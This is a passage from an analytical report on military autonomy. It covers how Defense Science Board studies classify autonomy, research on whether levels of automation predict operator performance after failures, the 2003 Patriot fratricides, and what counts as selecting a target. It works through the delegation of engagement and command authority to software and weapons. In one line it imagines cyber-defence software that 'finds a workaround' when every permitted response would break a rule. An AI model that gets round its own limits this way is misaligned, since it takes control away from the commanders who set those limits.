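A year after the report, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues defended and extended its conclusions in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). They report that the task force unanimously found definitions of levels irrelevant to the real problems. The essay is not an independent check, because one of the four writers, David Woods, had sat on the task force, and two others had co-written the earlier critique led by Johnson. They argue from existing research and present no new experiment.

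The seven myths are that:

1. autonomy has only one dimension;
2. levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for development roadmaps;
3. autonomy is a "widget", a separate component that engineers can add;
4. autonomous systems really are autonomous;
5. full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to collaborate;
6. machines simply replace or multiply human ability;
7. full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

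The discussion of the first myth is the most useful for classifying command software. It starts from Johnson and colleagues' distinction between a machine's self-sufficiency and its self-directedness, roughly its ability and its freedom. People over-trust a machine when they give it more freedom than its abilities justify, and under-use it when they give it less. As an example of under-use, Bradshaw and colleagues cite NASA's early Mars rovers. Failure would have been so expensive that engineers on Earth managed the rovers in detail and left their advanced functions partly unused.

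In the coastal operation, the distinction separates what the software can do from what it is allowed to do, which the Autonomous Control Levels combine. Software that can divide roles among four fighters might be over-trusted if a commander let it assign squadrons, and under-used if it could only offer suggestions to the flight leader. A machine with plenty of ability and freedom may still cause trouble because the people around it can't tell what it is doing or why. The pilots on the raid would need to know that the software had changed their roles, and preferably why.

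Bradshaw and colleagues add that levels, as a scale for dividing tasks, are of little help with teamwork, in which each member supports the others' performance. They also find that levels give software engineers too little guidance. Their criticism that levels are not "human-centered" is less convincing when applied to Parasuraman and colleagues, who made human performance their first test for choosing a level.

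The sixth and seventh myths help explain why drones needed so many people. Bradshaw and colleagues quote a "law of stretched systems", under which people use any improvement in a system to demand more from it. The growth from 20 patrols to 85 is an example. Planning software could have the same effect on a headquarters. If it cut the time to plan a raid from six hours to one, the commander might order more raids, and the staff would be as busy as before with less time to examine each plan.

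### What the Pentagon did with the advice

The Defense Science Board only advises, and the Pentagon followed its advice only in part. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, issued four months after the board's report, did not use echelons. The Pentagon released its next 25-year plan for unmanned systems on 23 December 2013, according to AIN's *Pentagon Issues 25-Year Unmanned Systems Roadmap* (2014), an aviation news report. The plan still referred to "various levels of autonomy" that guide how much and how often people must intervene. This usage is closer to Sheridan's original meaning than to a ladder of vehicle types, but the task force had asked the Pentagon to abandon the phrase.

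The clearest response was *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a research roadmap presented for the group that coordinated work on autonomy across the armed services. It began with the task force's framework, listing all three views, and then divided the research into four technical areas: perception and reasoning by machines, interaction between people and machines, teams of autonomous systems, and testing. The 2015 budget for this work was $149 million. Dividing research by technology makes sense for people who run laboratories, but it doesn't show which tier of command a project would serve. For example, a project on assigning tasks to a group of robots could help a flight leader or a mission commander.

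Levels also returned in a different form when Bornstein set the goal that a person and a machine together should be able to adjust the "level of authority" during a mission, according to the situation and how well each was performing. This follows the task force's point that roles change over time. Adjusting authority this way would be a large step if the software directed forces, because better measured performance does not in itself grant authority. Two years later, Schuette's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* repeated the slide on the framework and kept the four technical areas.

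The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) turned to wider use of autonomy in every domain of warfare. Scales of autonomy also continued to appear elsewhere, as in Baker and Phillips's 2025 scheme for spacecraft.

Murphy's later briefing, *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR*, applies the framework outside the military, to the collapse of an apartment building in Surfside, Florida. Drone teams from several agencies made about 600 flights there. Only the mapping flights were autonomous, and people still had to process the maps by hand. The teams passed over a drone with the most advanced obstacle avoidance and chose models that were reliable and easy to carry. According to Murphy, flying was easier than getting processed data quickly to the people who needed it. Better automation in the bottom tier would have done little for that bottleneck higher up. Murphy, one of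 the framework's designers, called it only a "good start".

### The case for a short label

People who write contracts and rules could object that they need something shorter. Without levels, a programme manager has to consider three tiers, three phases and five trade-offs. The Defense Science Board itself admits that programme managers may not know how to specify software for autonomy, so a framework with no ready-made wording might leave them worse off. Military lawyers have a similar problem, because the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons depends on whether a weapon falls into a category, and they can't determine that from a description such as "shared between the pilot and the computer, depending on the phase".

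The reply is sound, but it supports labels only for single functions, not for whole machines. "Semi-autonomous" is useful to a lawyer because it concerns only who selects the target. "Level 4 aircraft" is also short, but the lawyer would have to ask which functions the number covers and what the crew does. The task force wanted officials to use its framework when they approve a programme, and they could do so and then write the results as short requirements, such as "Software that assigns roles within a flight may change them only after the flight leader approves." A tester could check that rule in a simulator. It would not apply to the software that sends out the squadrons, so the air component would need a separate rule for its own tier.

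## Autonomy at rest and autonomy in motion

Software that assigns roles to four fighters and software that sends out whole squadrons might make similar calculations, but the first could run in a cockpit and the second on a server at headquarters. The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (Defense Science Board, 2016) classifies systems by where they operate. "Autonomy at rest" operates only virtually, in software such as planning programs and expert advisory systems. "Autonomy in motion" operates in the physical world, mainly in robots and autonomous vehicles. The study's commercial example is Amazon, which uses software to recommend products and robots to work in its warehouses.

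### A delegated decision within limits

The Defense Science Board's definition of autonomy covers both categories. Autonomy results from "delegation of a decision to an authorized entity", which may then act within specific boundaries. Here the entity is a software algorithm. To count as autonomous, a system must also be able to work out different courses of action and choose among them, based on its knowledge of the world, the situation and itself. A system that follows fixed rules without deviation is only automated.

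The 2016 standard for autonomy is narrower than the usage in the Board's 2012 report. There, autonomy meant automating a particular function within programmed limits, according to *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. The Harpy, which attacks radars that match a stored description, meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon but might be only automated by the 2016 standard.

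Under this definition, a system is autonomous only if someone has authorised it to decide and it is capable of deciding. The Autonomous Control Levels cover only capability, so if a commander stopped letting a group of drones divide targets among themselves, the drones would lose their autonomy in that task but stay at the same level.

Advisory systems fit this definition badly. One of the study's examples, IBM's Watson for Oncology, recommends treatments to cancer doctors within 30 seconds. The doctor still decides, so it is unclear which decision anyone has delegated. Perhaps it is the choice of which treatments to recommend, which can matter a great deal but is different from permission to act.

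The Defense Science Board argues only briefly for the split between rest and motion. The closest it comes to a reason is that the study of human–machine interaction has separate branches for software and for machines that contain software. It also points out that robots usually need extra sensors, motors and the ability to move. These are good engineering reasons to separate the two, since a planning program cannot collide with anything and a drone operator needs different displays from a staff officer, but they have little to do with who holds authority.

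### Projects of each kind

The Board recommended ten projects that could start immediately and five longer-term "stretch problems". It grouped the ten by mission area, such as protection or logistics, but most are easy to sort into the two categories. By a rough count, five are mainly software, three are built around vehicles, and two combine them. The table shows three examples of each, including one stretch problem.

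| Project | Category | What the system would do | What the Board recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air operations planning | At rest | Match aircraft to targets and revise the plan as events change | Competing teams, at about $25 million a year, until software can produce a new plan and order within an hour of target development |
| Cyber defence | At rest | Detect an attack, rank the permitted responses and carry one out | A limited demonstration within a year and full operation within three, at $50 million a year for two to three years |
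| Navy supply | At rest | Recommend supplies based on earlier missions, and move some critical items into position by itself | A two-year, $10 million demonstration |
| Mine hunting | In motion | Find and classify sea mines, then ask a remote operator to confirm | A three-year trial with fleet operators, at $60 million a year |
| Mobile minefield | In motion | Carry small armed underwater vehicles to an area and release them | A three-year, $60 million experiment |
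| Drones for small ground units | In motion | Divide requests from troops among ten or more aircraft | A three-year, $40 million project that includes a Marine Corps exercise |

The air planning project comes closest to the command of forces. When the study appeared, preparing the daily master air attack plan took as many as 50 people 12 hours, and they had to finish 24 hours before the aircraft flew. The Defense Science Board warned that a capable enemy could start one operation as a decoy and switch to another once it was too late for American planners to respond. In the coastal operation, the enemy might gather its launchers in the north while the staff worked on the plan, then drive them south overnight.

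American forces in Iraq had already partly avoided the delay by launching aircraft without preplanned targets and giving each one an area to cover. A later analysis cited in the study found that almost 80% of the targets struck had not been preplanned. The master plan still determined which aircraft went to which area, so faster planning software would affect even strikes on targets outside the plan. The Board added that software alone would not shorten the process, and that headquarters would also have to change how they organise and staff the work.

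### Putting staff software in the same frame

The best argument for the scheme is that it draws attention to software that most discussions of military autonomy ignored. The Defense Science Board observed that scepticism about military autonomy was almost entirely about weapons that might kill, although the overwhelming majority of potential uses were non-lethal. Coverage of the study shows how hard it was to shift attention to this software. Popular Science's *Pentagon Study Scrutinizes The Future Of Autonomous Robot War* opened with a scenario about networks of smart mines. C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, quoted the new definition and discussed drones, weapons and cyber tools, but did not mention the two categories or the air planning project.

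Directive 3000.09, the ICRC's definition and SIPRI's dataset all leave out headquarters software. In the 2016 study, a planning program and an underwater vehicle both count as autonomous if they meet the definition, and the Board's general recommendations apply to both. One recommendation is that teams playing the enemy should attack a system at every stage of its development. For a planning program that learns from experience, such a team might move dummy launchers in a regular pattern for a month, then change the pattern to see whether the program had learned it and now planned badly.

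The study also discusses command and control separately, calling it one of the most contentious applications of autonomy. In 2012 the Board had set aside the command of autonomous systems as an unsolved problem. Four years later it expected software to shorten the time needed to select targets and assign missions, and to help commanders redirect forces during a battle. It also reported that commanders had significant concerns. In response, it said that software should explain and justify its recommendations, and that only people should have the right to change a mission's parameters or the rules of engagement.

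A single definition of autonomy as a delegated decision, however, would have covered both kinds of system without dividing them. The two names mainly help readers notice that software without a body belongs in the discussion.

### Later use of the terms

According to NDU Press (2016), the study was one of two that informed Pentagon leaders about the Third Offset Strategy, an attempt to use new technology to keep an advantage over rivals such as China and Russia. Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense and the strategy's main advocate, told a conference that September that the armed forces should combine people and machines in "battle networks". He expected such a network to help commanders make decisions faster than ever, according to *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016).

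In *An extract from the chapter AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, Work continues to use the Board's terms, describing how autonomous systems "at rest and in motion" would spread through these networks and might lead to new ways of organising forces. In remarks reported by AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, he classed intelligence support and predictive maintenance tools as autonomy at rest, and weapons, platforms and robots as autonomy in motion. He also said China was pursuing advisory systems that would show commanders the possible outcomes of different battle plans.

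The Board's own projects include at-rest software that would act by itself, such as the cyber defence system. Work's examples make "at rest" sound more reassuring than it is in the study. He described the at-rest tools as forms of human–machine collaboration, so a reader who knew the term only from his examples might assume that at-rest software only helps people decide.

Other writers used different categories. CNAS (2020) described autonomy throughout networks for sensing, command, weapons effects and supply, and at the tactical, operational and strategic levels of war. These categories are more informative about command because they separate a program for strategic planning from one for a single patrol. Greg Zacharias, the Air Force's chief scientist from 2015 to 2018, wrote about both vehicles and "networked enterprises", according to Air University Press. Air & Space Forces Magazine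 reports that he urged the service to stop thinking mainly in terms of platforms.

The Board's two terms are less informative about the AI agents that companies now market to military planners. An agent that only drafted a plan and an agent that put it into effect would both count as autonomy at rest.

### Whether "at rest" means command

In the four cases below, the division between autonomy at rest and autonomy in motion doesn't match the division between command and combat. The two are easy to confuse because planning happens on computers at headquarters, while missiles and drones move.

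| Case | Example | What the system may decide | Authority it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory software at rest | A tool that offers the joint force commander three courses of action | Which options to show | None, though it influences the commander |
| Software at rest that issues orders | The air planning program, with permission to send its orders | Which squadron attacks which targets tonight | Authority over forces |
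| A vehicle that directs only itself | The mine-hunting underwater vehicle | Where to steer, and what looks like a mine | Neither kind, while a person controls the disposal of mines |
| A vehicle that tasks others | A drone that assigns jobs to the rest of its team | Which drone helps which platoon | Authority over forces, on a small scale |

The first two cases could involve the same program on the same server. On Monday it sends its plan to the air component commander, who approves it and issues the order. On Tuesday the commander lets it issue orders directly. The program now commands squadrons but is still at rest. The Navy supply project involves a milder version of this change, because the software would make recommendations and also move some critical supplies by itself. If it sent too few anti-radar missiles to the northern airfield, the squadron there could not attack the radars,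 even if its commander wanted to.

The mine-hunting vehicle moves, but it has no authority to direct anyone else. In the Board's proposal, it sends each identification to a remote operator for confirmation, and an operator controls the separate vehicle that destroys the mine. If the Navy later let the system destroy mines without an operator's confirmation, the system would gain a power much like engagement authority but would still have no authority over forces.

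In the fourth case, troops on the ground tell the drones what they need and leave the details to the software. The Defense Science Board describes how the team would organise itself to meet the needs of several units, but doesn't discuss what happens when there are too few drones. If two platoons ask for jamming at once and only one drone can jam, software has to decide which platoon goes first. Setting priorities among units is a commander's job, even when it concerns one drone for ten minutes. The software might run on a lead drone or be spread across the team, but either way it would be autonomy in motion.

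The mobile minefield is harder to classify because, although it falls into one category, it could include both engagement authority and authority over forces. The smaller vehicles would have engagement authority because they would recognise and attack ships. Ideally, they would also reposition themselves to fill gaps in the minefield. As proposed, the large vehicle that releases them is mostly a carrier, since people choose the area and send the message that activates the weapons. It would gain some authority over forces if it could choose where and when to release them.

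Software at rest can also hold engagement authority. A program at headquarters might examine the drone's images of the truck on the coast road and clear a crew to fire, replacing the officer who approves strikes. The cyber defence project comes close to this, because the software would choose a response within its legal limits and carry it out. The response might target the attacking program or the computers that support it. If every effective response would break a rule, the software would have to report the conflict and find a workaround or request a waiver.

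The categories are still a useful first guess. Planning programs need a lot of data and reliable communications, which are easier to provide at headquarters, while physical weapons have to travel to their targets. In most armed forces, software that influences whole squadrons will probably stay at rest for years. But this depends on where engineers find it convenient to put the computer. The Defense Science Board itself lists command among the functions that uncrewed aircraft might take over from crewed ones in hard-to-reach areas. If the air component moved its planning program onto such an aircraft, the program would become autonomy in motion but would still send the same orders to the same squadrons.

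A rule based on the categories would have the same problem. If a ministry required human approval only for autonomy in motion, the rule would cover a drone that chose its own route home but not a server that sent two squadrons into battle. The Board's definition is a better basis because it includes both a decision and its boundaries. For example, a commander might write that the air planning program may move aircraft between targets already on the approved list, but may not add a target, take aircraft away from the transports' escort or send anyone across a neighbour's border.

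## Do stages and levels predict how people perform?

A commander who lets an air planning program move aircraft between approved targets, and do nothing more, still depends on the staff to notice when it moves them badly. How quickly they notice may depend on how much of their work the program does. Christopher Wickens, who wrote the four-stage model with Parasuraman and Sheridan, claims with several colleagues that a system's stages and levels roughly predict how people will perform with it. They say that the more the software does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform once it fails. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control-room crews in nuclear plant simulators, reply that this prediction does not hold for trained people doing their real jobs.

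If Wickens is right, an official can partly predict how a crew will cope when its console goes wrong by knowing whether the console picks targets or only labels them. But if Jamieson and Skraaning are right, the official has to test the crew, because the console's profile only describes who does what.

### The lumberjack effect

Wickens and his colleagues call their claim the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended it in 2020 in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, using the example of software that helps surgeons find their way inside a patient. While the software works, surgeons with a highly automated version should be faster and more accurate and find the work easier. If it fails, they should do worse than surgeons whose version automated less.

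This happens because people lose track of work they no longer do. A crew that receives a recommended target can manage without knowing which trucks passed and where they went, so if the software fails, the crew must first find out what is happening on the road. In *From Here to Autonomy*, Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, describes a related "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators lose situation awareness and become less likely to be able to take over. Better software therefore doesn't remove the problem, and may make the rare failure worse.

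To test the claim, the researchers compared systems by their "degree of automation". One system has a higher degree than another if it works at a higher level within the same stage, if its automation reaches a later stage, or both. The ship's gun has a higher degree in automatic mode than in command mode, since the two modes differ only at the decision stage. But the drone's recognition aid and the artillery computer can't be ranked, because the aid does more of the searching and identifying while the computer does more of the choosing and firing. There is no common unit for comparing these two kinds of help, so the theory can't be used to make a prediction for that pair.

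Wickens and his colleagues expect the greatest harm when automation moves from analysing information to choosing an action. Directive 3000.09 uses a different boundary. Software that recommends a single target and waits for an officer's approval may well belong to a semi-autonomous weapon, but it has already moved into choosing an action, as has the planning tool that offers the joint force commander three courses of action.

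### Eighteen experiments

The main evidence is a meta-analysis that Wickens published in 2014 with Linda Onnasch, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. It combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The tasks ranged from air traffic control to process control, and few of the experiments measured every outcome the researchers were interested in.

Since the experiments used such different measures, the researchers reduced each one to rankings. They ranked the versions of a system by degree of automation, then ranked them by how well people did, and gave tied ranks to versions whose results did not differ significantly. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to +1. Without ties, it is

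tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

Suppose an engineer builds three versions of the launcher aid, from least to most automated, and makes each one fail. Crews cope best with the least automated version and worst with the middle one. They do better with the more automated version in one of the three possible pairs and worse in the other two, so tau is (1 − 2) / 3, or about −0.33. The overall result for failures in the 2014 study was almost exactly the same.

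| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four correlations are in the direction the theory predicts, but the evidence is weaker for those lower in the table. Results on workload were mixed, and in two experiments people reported a much higher workload with more automation. For situation awareness, five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

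The researchers then looked at the six experiments in which automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, and found a correlation of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure is the most striking in the study but also the least certain, because it comes from four experiments at most. Two of the six have no result for breakdowns in the summary that Jamieson and Skraaning later published.

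Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. A correlation of −0.90 means that crews nearly always did worse with the more automated version, but "worse" could mean half a second slower or a crashed aircraft. A designer can't tell from these figures whether easier routine work is worth having failures that are harder to handle. That also depends on how often the system fails, which depends on the software and its surroundings.

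Automation may not improve even routine performance in practice. The U.S. Air Force has listed as a known problem that decision aids slow people's decisions, often without the hoped-for gain in accuracy. Yet the trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure is often quoted as settled. Johnson (2025), in a paper about industrial work, cites the 2014 study for "clear trade-offs" between the two.

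### Experiments with targets and aircraft

One of the six border-crossing experiments is unusually close to military command. In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman gave people a simulated "sensor to shooter" task, matching enemy units on a map with friendly units that could attack them. Some participants' software only supplied information about the possible pairings, while other versions helped with the decision by ranking the pairings, cutting them to a short list or recommending one. Each kind of help came in a more reliable and a less reliable form.

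When the software was right, people decided faster than they did unaided. When the generally reliable software was wrong, people made less accurate decisions, and accuracy fell further with all three kinds of decision help than with information alone. With the less reliable software, the loss of accuracy no longer differed between decision help and information alone. One explanation is that people had learned to check software that was often wrong, whatever kind of help it gave. That fits Endsley's conundrum better than a simple rule that later stages are more dangerous. It also suggests that a forecast based on stages alone would be wrong for an aid that everyone distrusts.

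The participants assigned units, which is a small part of authority over forces. But each choice was brief and had a right answer that the experimenters knew. A joint force commander's decision to blind a network instead of hunting launchers has no known right answer, and won't have one for days.

*Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) compared two levels of automation in firing a weapon. In the partly automated condition, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot controlled weapon release. In the fully automated condition, the computer controlled release too. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when they kept control of release, and the paper recommends that they keep it on grounds of performance alone. This suggests that human control need not reduce speed. The result is weaker evidence about failures, since a pilot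 may monitor the instruments attentively and still accept a wrong identification.

Professional operators can also perform worse when automation makes mistakes. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) gave controllers a tool that warned of conflicts between aircraft. Controllers found conflicts better and sooner with a reliable tool than without one, but their performance fell significantly when the tool was imperfect. This doesn't test the lumberjack effect, because a worse tool would help less at any level of automation, and the experiment didn't vary how much of the controllers' work the tool did.

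### Nuclear crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 study used participants who weren't students, and they report those four separately. Airline pilots in a realistic simulator did better with more automation. Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure, and neither did military personnel using a futuristic system. In the fourth experiment, military personnel who were new to the task did worse at routine work with more automation, the opposite of the prediction.

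Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that there is little evidence for the model in complex work. They add that removing the experiments on complex work from the meta-analysis would probably make it better at predicting how students do simple tasks after a few hours' training.

The criticism of the sample is fair, but the conclusion needs more caution. Only the controllers' experiment has a figure for performance after a breakdown, and a correlation of zero here means only that no difference was statistically significant. One of the four experiments had six participants and another had three for each level of automation, which is too few to detect most real effects.

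As evidence, Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), list simulator studies going back to 1997, many of them at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway. The fullest test is in their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. They were guided by a computerised procedure system, which they used in four forms, one manual and three with increasing automation. During each run, a valve in the simulated plant failed to close.

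More automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with the valve or lower their workload, and their measured situation awareness rose. The lumberjack effect predicts the opposite for all three.

Wickens and his colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their best point is that the procedure system worked throughout and the fault was in the plant. The equivalent on the coast road would be an aid that correctly identifies the launcher, after which the missile fails to leave its rail. Good software might well help a crew through that. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the aid itself, such as when it labels a bus as a launcher or goes blank. Jamieson and Skraaning's crews faced a kind of trouble that operators really meet, but their performance doesn't show how crews cope when the aid fails.

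Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness, because operators rated how important various readings were rather than reporting what the readings showed. A gunner may know that a target's altitude matters without knowing that this target is climbing. The operators themselves reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues say the 2020 paper gives this too little weight. Such ratings can be wrong, but crews who say they are losing touch with the plant should be taken seriously, especially when the objective test didn't include the failure they would be worried about.

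Finally, the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show that half of the trade-off, and with only eight crews it might have missed the other half. Every run also involved a valve that stayed open. By the second run, crews had good reason to look for one, whereas automation failures are dangerous mostly because they are unexpected.

For these reasons the nuclear experiment doesn't refute the lumberjack effect, but it does weaken the claim that the effect holds for every crew and every fault. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the evidence on complex simulations ambiguous and ask for more work of the same sort.

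### The 2018 exchange over levels

The dispute over nuclear crews grew out of a wider argument in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, published in 2018 after some replies had appeared online in 2017. David Kaber, who had spent years experimenting with levels of automation, opened the argument by listing their problems, including that they do not identify who is responsible for what a system does. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he accepted that experimental results were inconsistent but wanted to keep the approach and make the levels finer. His later slides, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019), call for descriptions of how people actually respond to each level, for designers to use.

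Jamieson and Skraaning wanted researchers to be willing to give up the levels. Kaber had defended the levels partly because they were convenient, but Jamieson and Skraaning questioned how convenient a model that predicts badly can be. They doubted that a finer scale would help, since nobody has the performance data it would need. A 1985 review had already predicted that such data would probably never exist.

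Their strongest evidence came from people who had tried to use levels at work. An American aviation working group found that several airlines had adopted rigid definitions of levels and then dropped them, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that can't be ranked from low to high. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anybody in the room found levels useful, and nobody said yes. These cases are evidence against levels as a working tool, but weaker evidence against the lumberjack effect, since a pilot who doesn't think in levels could still lose track of the aircraft when the automation does too much.

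Other replies, such as those by Wickens and Sheridan, fell between these positions. Wickens offered a partial defence, and Sheridan doubted that dividing work between people and machines could become a science. Miller (2017) objected to levels of any kind, because they cut a continuous range of relationships into blocks and treat everything within a block as the same. Using the example of an e-mail filter, he found that a single level for the whole filter hides much of what it does to different messages, and that separate levels for its stages do too.

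The launcher aid might discard obvious cars without telling anyone, put doubtful trucks in a queue, and sound an alarm for a likely launcher. Here too, an average level for "information analysis" describes none of these behaviors. If people's reactions depend on such details, a forecast made from the average will often be wrong.

EE World quotes another contributor, John Lee, who thought that looking at automated vehicles from several angles might work better than continuing to refine the question of "who does what". *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018) supports Kaber's article but recommends more complex laboratory work and studies of people in the field. Endsley still uses levels, as one design choice among several. In her slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, designers also decide which functions to automate and when, and the level for a task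 can change as needs change.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich offered a replacement, built on their earlier argument about how people and machines depend on each other. Their method breaks the work into small tasks and identifies who could do each one alone, who could do part of it and who could help. The designer then works out what each party has to see, predict and be able to redirect. For the launcher aid, the designer would ask whether the analyst can see which trucks the software rejected, guess when it will be wrong (in fog, for example) and tell it to look again.

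These questions are better than "which level?" for somebody building the aid, but they may not predict performance. Two aids could differ in what they let the analyst see and redirect, and an experiment would still have to establish how much that difference mattered when the aid failed. Under the interdependence approach, designers do that work for each system, while Wickens is trying to spare them some of it.

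Jamieson and Skraaning end with questions that levels of automation had not helped them answer when they designed control rooms for highly automated plants. Should operators deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represents them all? Should one crew member handle the exchange with the software, or should the whole crew hear it? A headquarters that installs a planning tool faces the same questions.

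### Patriot in 2003

The best-known military failures of this kind happened early in the Iraq War. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot. In both cases the system classified a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile, and the people in charge of the launchers did not correct the error in time.

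The cases fit the lumberjack effect. Patriot automated most target detection and classification, and its crews had become supervisors with very little time to question what they saw. Trained soldiers with real missiles made the mistake, so it also happens outside laboratory studies of students. Wickens and colleagues similarly cite aviation accident reports, which often name loss of awareness as a possible cause.

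Two shootdowns still can't show that a lower degree of automation would have done better, because there is no comparison with the same batteries operated manually in the same war. The system also intercepted Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same weeks, and a slower crew might have let some through. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown pointed to other causes as well: overly broad criteria for recognising anti-radar missiles, a battery working without its normal link to headquarters, and a probable fault in the aircraft's identification equipment. A crew that classified the Tornado by hand would also have lacked that link and received no identification signal from the aircraft.

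Accidents also show only the failures that ended badly. If crews caught ten other misclassified aircraft that spring, the lumberjack forecast would look much weaker, but nobody counted those catches as carefully. The Patriot cases are good evidence that trained people can accept a wrong classification in combat, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the stage or level of automation caused them to accept it.

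### An experiment that could settle it

The two sides disagree about experts, complex work and which kind of failure to study, so a useful experiment would have to include all three. Serving air defence crews could track aircraft and missiles in a simulator, using one of two versions of the same software. One version would classify each object and show its evidence. The other would also choose which object to engage and submit that choice for the crew's approval. Both would have the same sensors, classifier and error rate. After several hours without an error, both would classify the same friendly airliner as a missile.

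Each crew could have only one such surprise. Once it has seen the software fail, it will look for the next failure, and the experiment will measure something else. So the two versions need separate groups of crews, and that makes the experiment expensive. Suppose 30% of crews with the classifying version would shoot down the airliner, against 60% with the choosing version. The usual approximation for the number of crews in each group, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, is

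n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 40

That makes about 80 crews in all, ten times as many as the nuclear experiment had. If the true gap were 15 points instead of 30, each group would need about 160 crews. The dispute has probably lasted mainly because licensed operators, unlike students, are hard to recruit in such numbers.

The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has partly got round the shortage. It says its research programme collects data from novices, operators and former licence holders on tasks specific to nuclear plants. An air defence version could run retired crews and students through the same scenario. If both groups mistook the airliner for a threat equally often, Wickens could use laboratory results with more confidence. If students did much worse, Jamieson and Skraaning would have evidence that expertise affects the results. The experimenters would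 also need a scenario in which the software works but a launcher jams, to see whether the nuclear result holds for that kind of failure and no other.

Even then, the answer would hold for aids that classify and recommend. Wickens and colleagues assembled their 18 experiments in 2013, and newer software can also explain its reasons in fluent prose. A wrong recommendation may be harder to reject when it comes with a plausible argument than when it is a bare label, or the argument may give an alert officer something to check. The degree of automation would be the same in both cases.

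### Staffs

Nearly all of this evidence concerns one person at a screen. The main exception is the nuclear control-room crews, but each crew is only a few people in one room dealing with one plant. A joint force headquarters has hundreds of people working in shifts. Its specialists see different parts of the plan, and its commanders rarely see the raw data.

It is hard to say which way this changes the forecast. More people might catch more mistakes. A logistics officer could notice that the planning tool's plan sends too few anti-radar missiles north, even if the operations staff missed it. But each section may also assume that another has checked the tool's estimate, and once three officers have built their own work on it, four sources seem to agree.

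The idea of "taking over" also fits a staff badly. When the ship's gun fails, the sailor has to act within seconds, and an experimenter can time the response. A planning tool may fail by leaving the longer route for the transports off the commander's list. No alarm sounds, and the staff may carry out the remaining plan so well that their routine performance would look excellent by any measure in the 2014 study.

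An experiment could still detect this, but it would be slow. Several staffs would plan the same operation over several days, some with a tool that only analyses the enemy network and others with one that also proposes courses of action. The experimenters would plant an error in both tools, such as the old position of launchers that had moved two days earlier, and record when, if ever, somebody asked where the launchers were. Experienced commanders who didn't know which staff had used which tool would then judge the plans. The main difficulty would be finding enough staffs, since each would yield a single result.

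## Which step counts as selecting a target?

Directive 3000.09, the ICRC's definition and the United Nations text of September 2026 all depend on who or what "selects" a target, but none of them ties the word to a single step of the targeting cycle. In an ordinary strike, at least five steps could count as selection. This is a problem for lawyers and diplomats, and for experimenters, who need to know when a staff chose a target before they can test whether the staff can catch a wrong choice.

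### Five candidates in one strike

Suppose two of the coastal network's four fixed radars stand in the north, eight kilometres apart, and both are on the joint target list. On the first night the drone unit launches a loitering munition that, like the Harpy, homes on radar emissions. The munition circles over a rectangle of land containing both radars and dives on whichever transmits first.

| Step | What people have settled by then | Who selected the radar, if selection happens here |
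|---|---|---|
| Approving the target list | Both radars are lawful targets and worth attacking | The commander, on the validation board's advice |
| Matching a weapon | A munition that homes on radar emissions will do the job | Weapons specialists, who chose a type of target |
| Fixing a position | Where each radar stands | Intelligence analysts |
| Approving the attack | Launch tonight, into this rectangle | The officer with engagement authority, who chose the pair |
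| The seeker's final lock | Nothing more | The munition |

Most of the legal work happens when the staff draws up the list, but the list is a poor record of decisions to attack. Some targets on it fall below the cut line and may not be attacked, and aircraft may attack the seventh launcher before anyone has listed it.

Fixing a position seems too early to count as selecting a target, since a crew can locate a truck exactly and let it drive on. For a bomb that flies to coordinates, though, the fix determines which building it hits. If an analyst enters a clinic's coordinates by mistake, the bomb flies to the clinic, even if the officer approved an attack on another building. Matching a weapon to a target usually determines only how to attack, but choosing a homing weapon also limits what the attack can hit. A munition that recognises only radar emissions can't find a command post and may home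 in on any radar.

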